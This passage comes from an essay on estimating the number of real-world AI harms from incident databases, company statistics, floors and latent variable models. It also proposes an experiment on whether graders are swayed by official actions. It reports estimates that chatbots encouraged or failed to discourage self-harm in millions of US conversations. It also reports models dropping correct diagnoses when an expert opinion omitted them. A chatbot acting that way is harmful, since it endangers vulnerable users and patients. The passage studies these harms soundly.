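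For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of chatbot use to study conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose, but their share fell from 60% to about a third.

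Those figures count bad responses, not injuries. Applying them to other chatbots means assuming that those chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users. The figures also depend on what OpenAI chose to measure and publish, and researchers would have much less to work with if a company published nothing.

Capture-recapture needs two independent lists. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably aren't independent because they draw on many of the same news sources, so the estimate would tend to be too low.

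Lists from different kinds of observer would be more useful. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. For wrongful benefit decisions, researchers could compare appeals with the records of debt advice charities. As with injury records, this comparison would still miss people who would never appeal or contact a charity.

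Mengesha and colleagues use the number of harms recorded in incident databases as a lower bound on the true number. They represent an uncertain estimate as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, running from the estimate divided by a factor u to the estimate multiplied by u. They then cut off any part of the distribution below the lower bound. If the estimate is 1,000 and u is 2, the range is 500 to 2,000. A lower bound of 50 would change almost nothing, while one of 1,000 would remove the lower half of the distribution and raise its median to about 1,270.

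The method assumes that the recorded harms happened and that nobody has counted them twice. Neither assumption is safe with AI data. For the chatbot question, a language model found 12 matching records from 2025 in the AI Incident Database and estimated that they contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these came from two general stories, one about OpenAI's user statistics and one about harmful chatbot characters. Only six of the records described individual cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for the same year, but only three cases, with four harms in total, remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. A minimum of four harms is believable but of little use to a policymaker assessing a problem that may involve millions of conversations.

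Floors also depend on institutions. The language model counted 15 to 71 wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors in the United States in 2024, while a list by the American Civil Liberties Union had two. Mengesha and colleagues note that such figures include only cases that reached a court or the press. Where courts and newspapers are weak, the floor may be zero even if police wrongly arrest many people. A floor can therefore support a claim of "at least this many" in one country, but comparing floors between countries would again treat institutional response as a measure of harm.

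Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals because a constant bias cancels out when years are compared. But an election, a new complaints website or a famous lawsuit can change the share of harms that gets recorded from one year to the next.

A latent variable is something researchers can't observe directly but infer from several imperfect indicators, much as an examiner infers ability from answers to many questions. In work published in 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss used a latent variable model to study torture, political killings and other abuses by governments. Scores based on yearly human rights reports had suggested little improvement over several decades. Fariss argued that the reports' writers had become stricter, looking harder for abuse and counting more acts as abuse. His model allowed their standard to change over time but held constant the standard for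 records of mass killings and similar events. On that assumption, it estimated that governments' respect for these rights had improved.

A source that uses the same method every year makes it possible to separate changes in harm from changes in reporting. Suppose a news database lists 100 wrongful benefit decisions one year and 200 the next. Harm may have doubled, or journalists may have become twice as likely to report it, and we can't tell which from the database alone. If auditors using the same method in both years found 500 wrongful decisions and then 550, harm rose by only 10%, while the database's coverage rose from 20% to about 36%.

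AI data has no obvious equivalent of those auditors. The main databases share sources, the technology changes quickly, and most systems have only a few years of records. If reporting improves in every source at once, the improvement may look like a rise in harm in a latent variable model. If the supposedly constant source changes too, the correction will be wrong. Even a good model usually produces a relative score for each country and year, so it can't replace a count of victims. Regularly auditing a few types of AI decision would help more than building a more elaborate model of the same news reports.

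### Do official actions influence graders?

A scale may have no response criterion and still produce grades that depend on official action, because graders read about fines and rulings in the incident reports. An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would write two descriptions of each incident, identical except that one mentions the official action, and assign them to graders at random. No grader would see both descriptions of the same incident. Since severity levels only have an order, the result should be a difference in shares and not in averages:

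reliance = share graded 4 or above with the action shown − share graded 4 or above with it hidden

If graders put 45% of incidents at level 4 or above when they see the official action and 30% when they don't, their reliance on it is 15 percentage points. With 200 independent grades in each group, the margin of error would be about 9 points, so the experiment could detect a 15-point effect but not a much smaller one.

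Both descriptions must include everything officials discovered about the harm. If only the first mentions the 40,000 other people in Marta's case, graders should grade it higher, but because of the better evidence and not the fine. A third description could add "no authority has acted". If that sentence lowers the grade, graders are penalising people like Joseph for the lack of official action. The researchers should report the two effects separately, since increases for some incidents and decreases for others could cancel out if combined.

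Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in medicine in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave language models 61 difficult medical cases, first alone and then with an expert doctor's opinion, and told the models to do their own analysis. The share of runs in which a model listed at least three of the doctor's suggested diagnoses rose from 65.8% without the opinion to 93.5% with it. The baseline matters because a model and a doctor will often agree independently. When the researchers gave an opinion that left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for the worst-affected model.

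These results concern diagnoses, so they don't show how much a fine would influence a severity grade. But they are a reason to hide official actions from a language model instead of telling it to ignore them. The MIT tracker's method partly does this by grading from a list of harms. However, that list is written from the full reports in an earlier step, so a test would have to cover both steps.

Famous incidents would be difficult to use in this test, because graders may already know, for example, that authorities investigated Grok. Researchers could use obscure incidents or change the names and places. They should also compare some of the grades with an independent measure of the harm, such as payment records, because graders can ignore official action and still be wrong. If graders put Joseph's eviction at level 2 whether or not they are told about the fines, but the scale's criteria support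 level 4, hiding the fines won't correct the grade.
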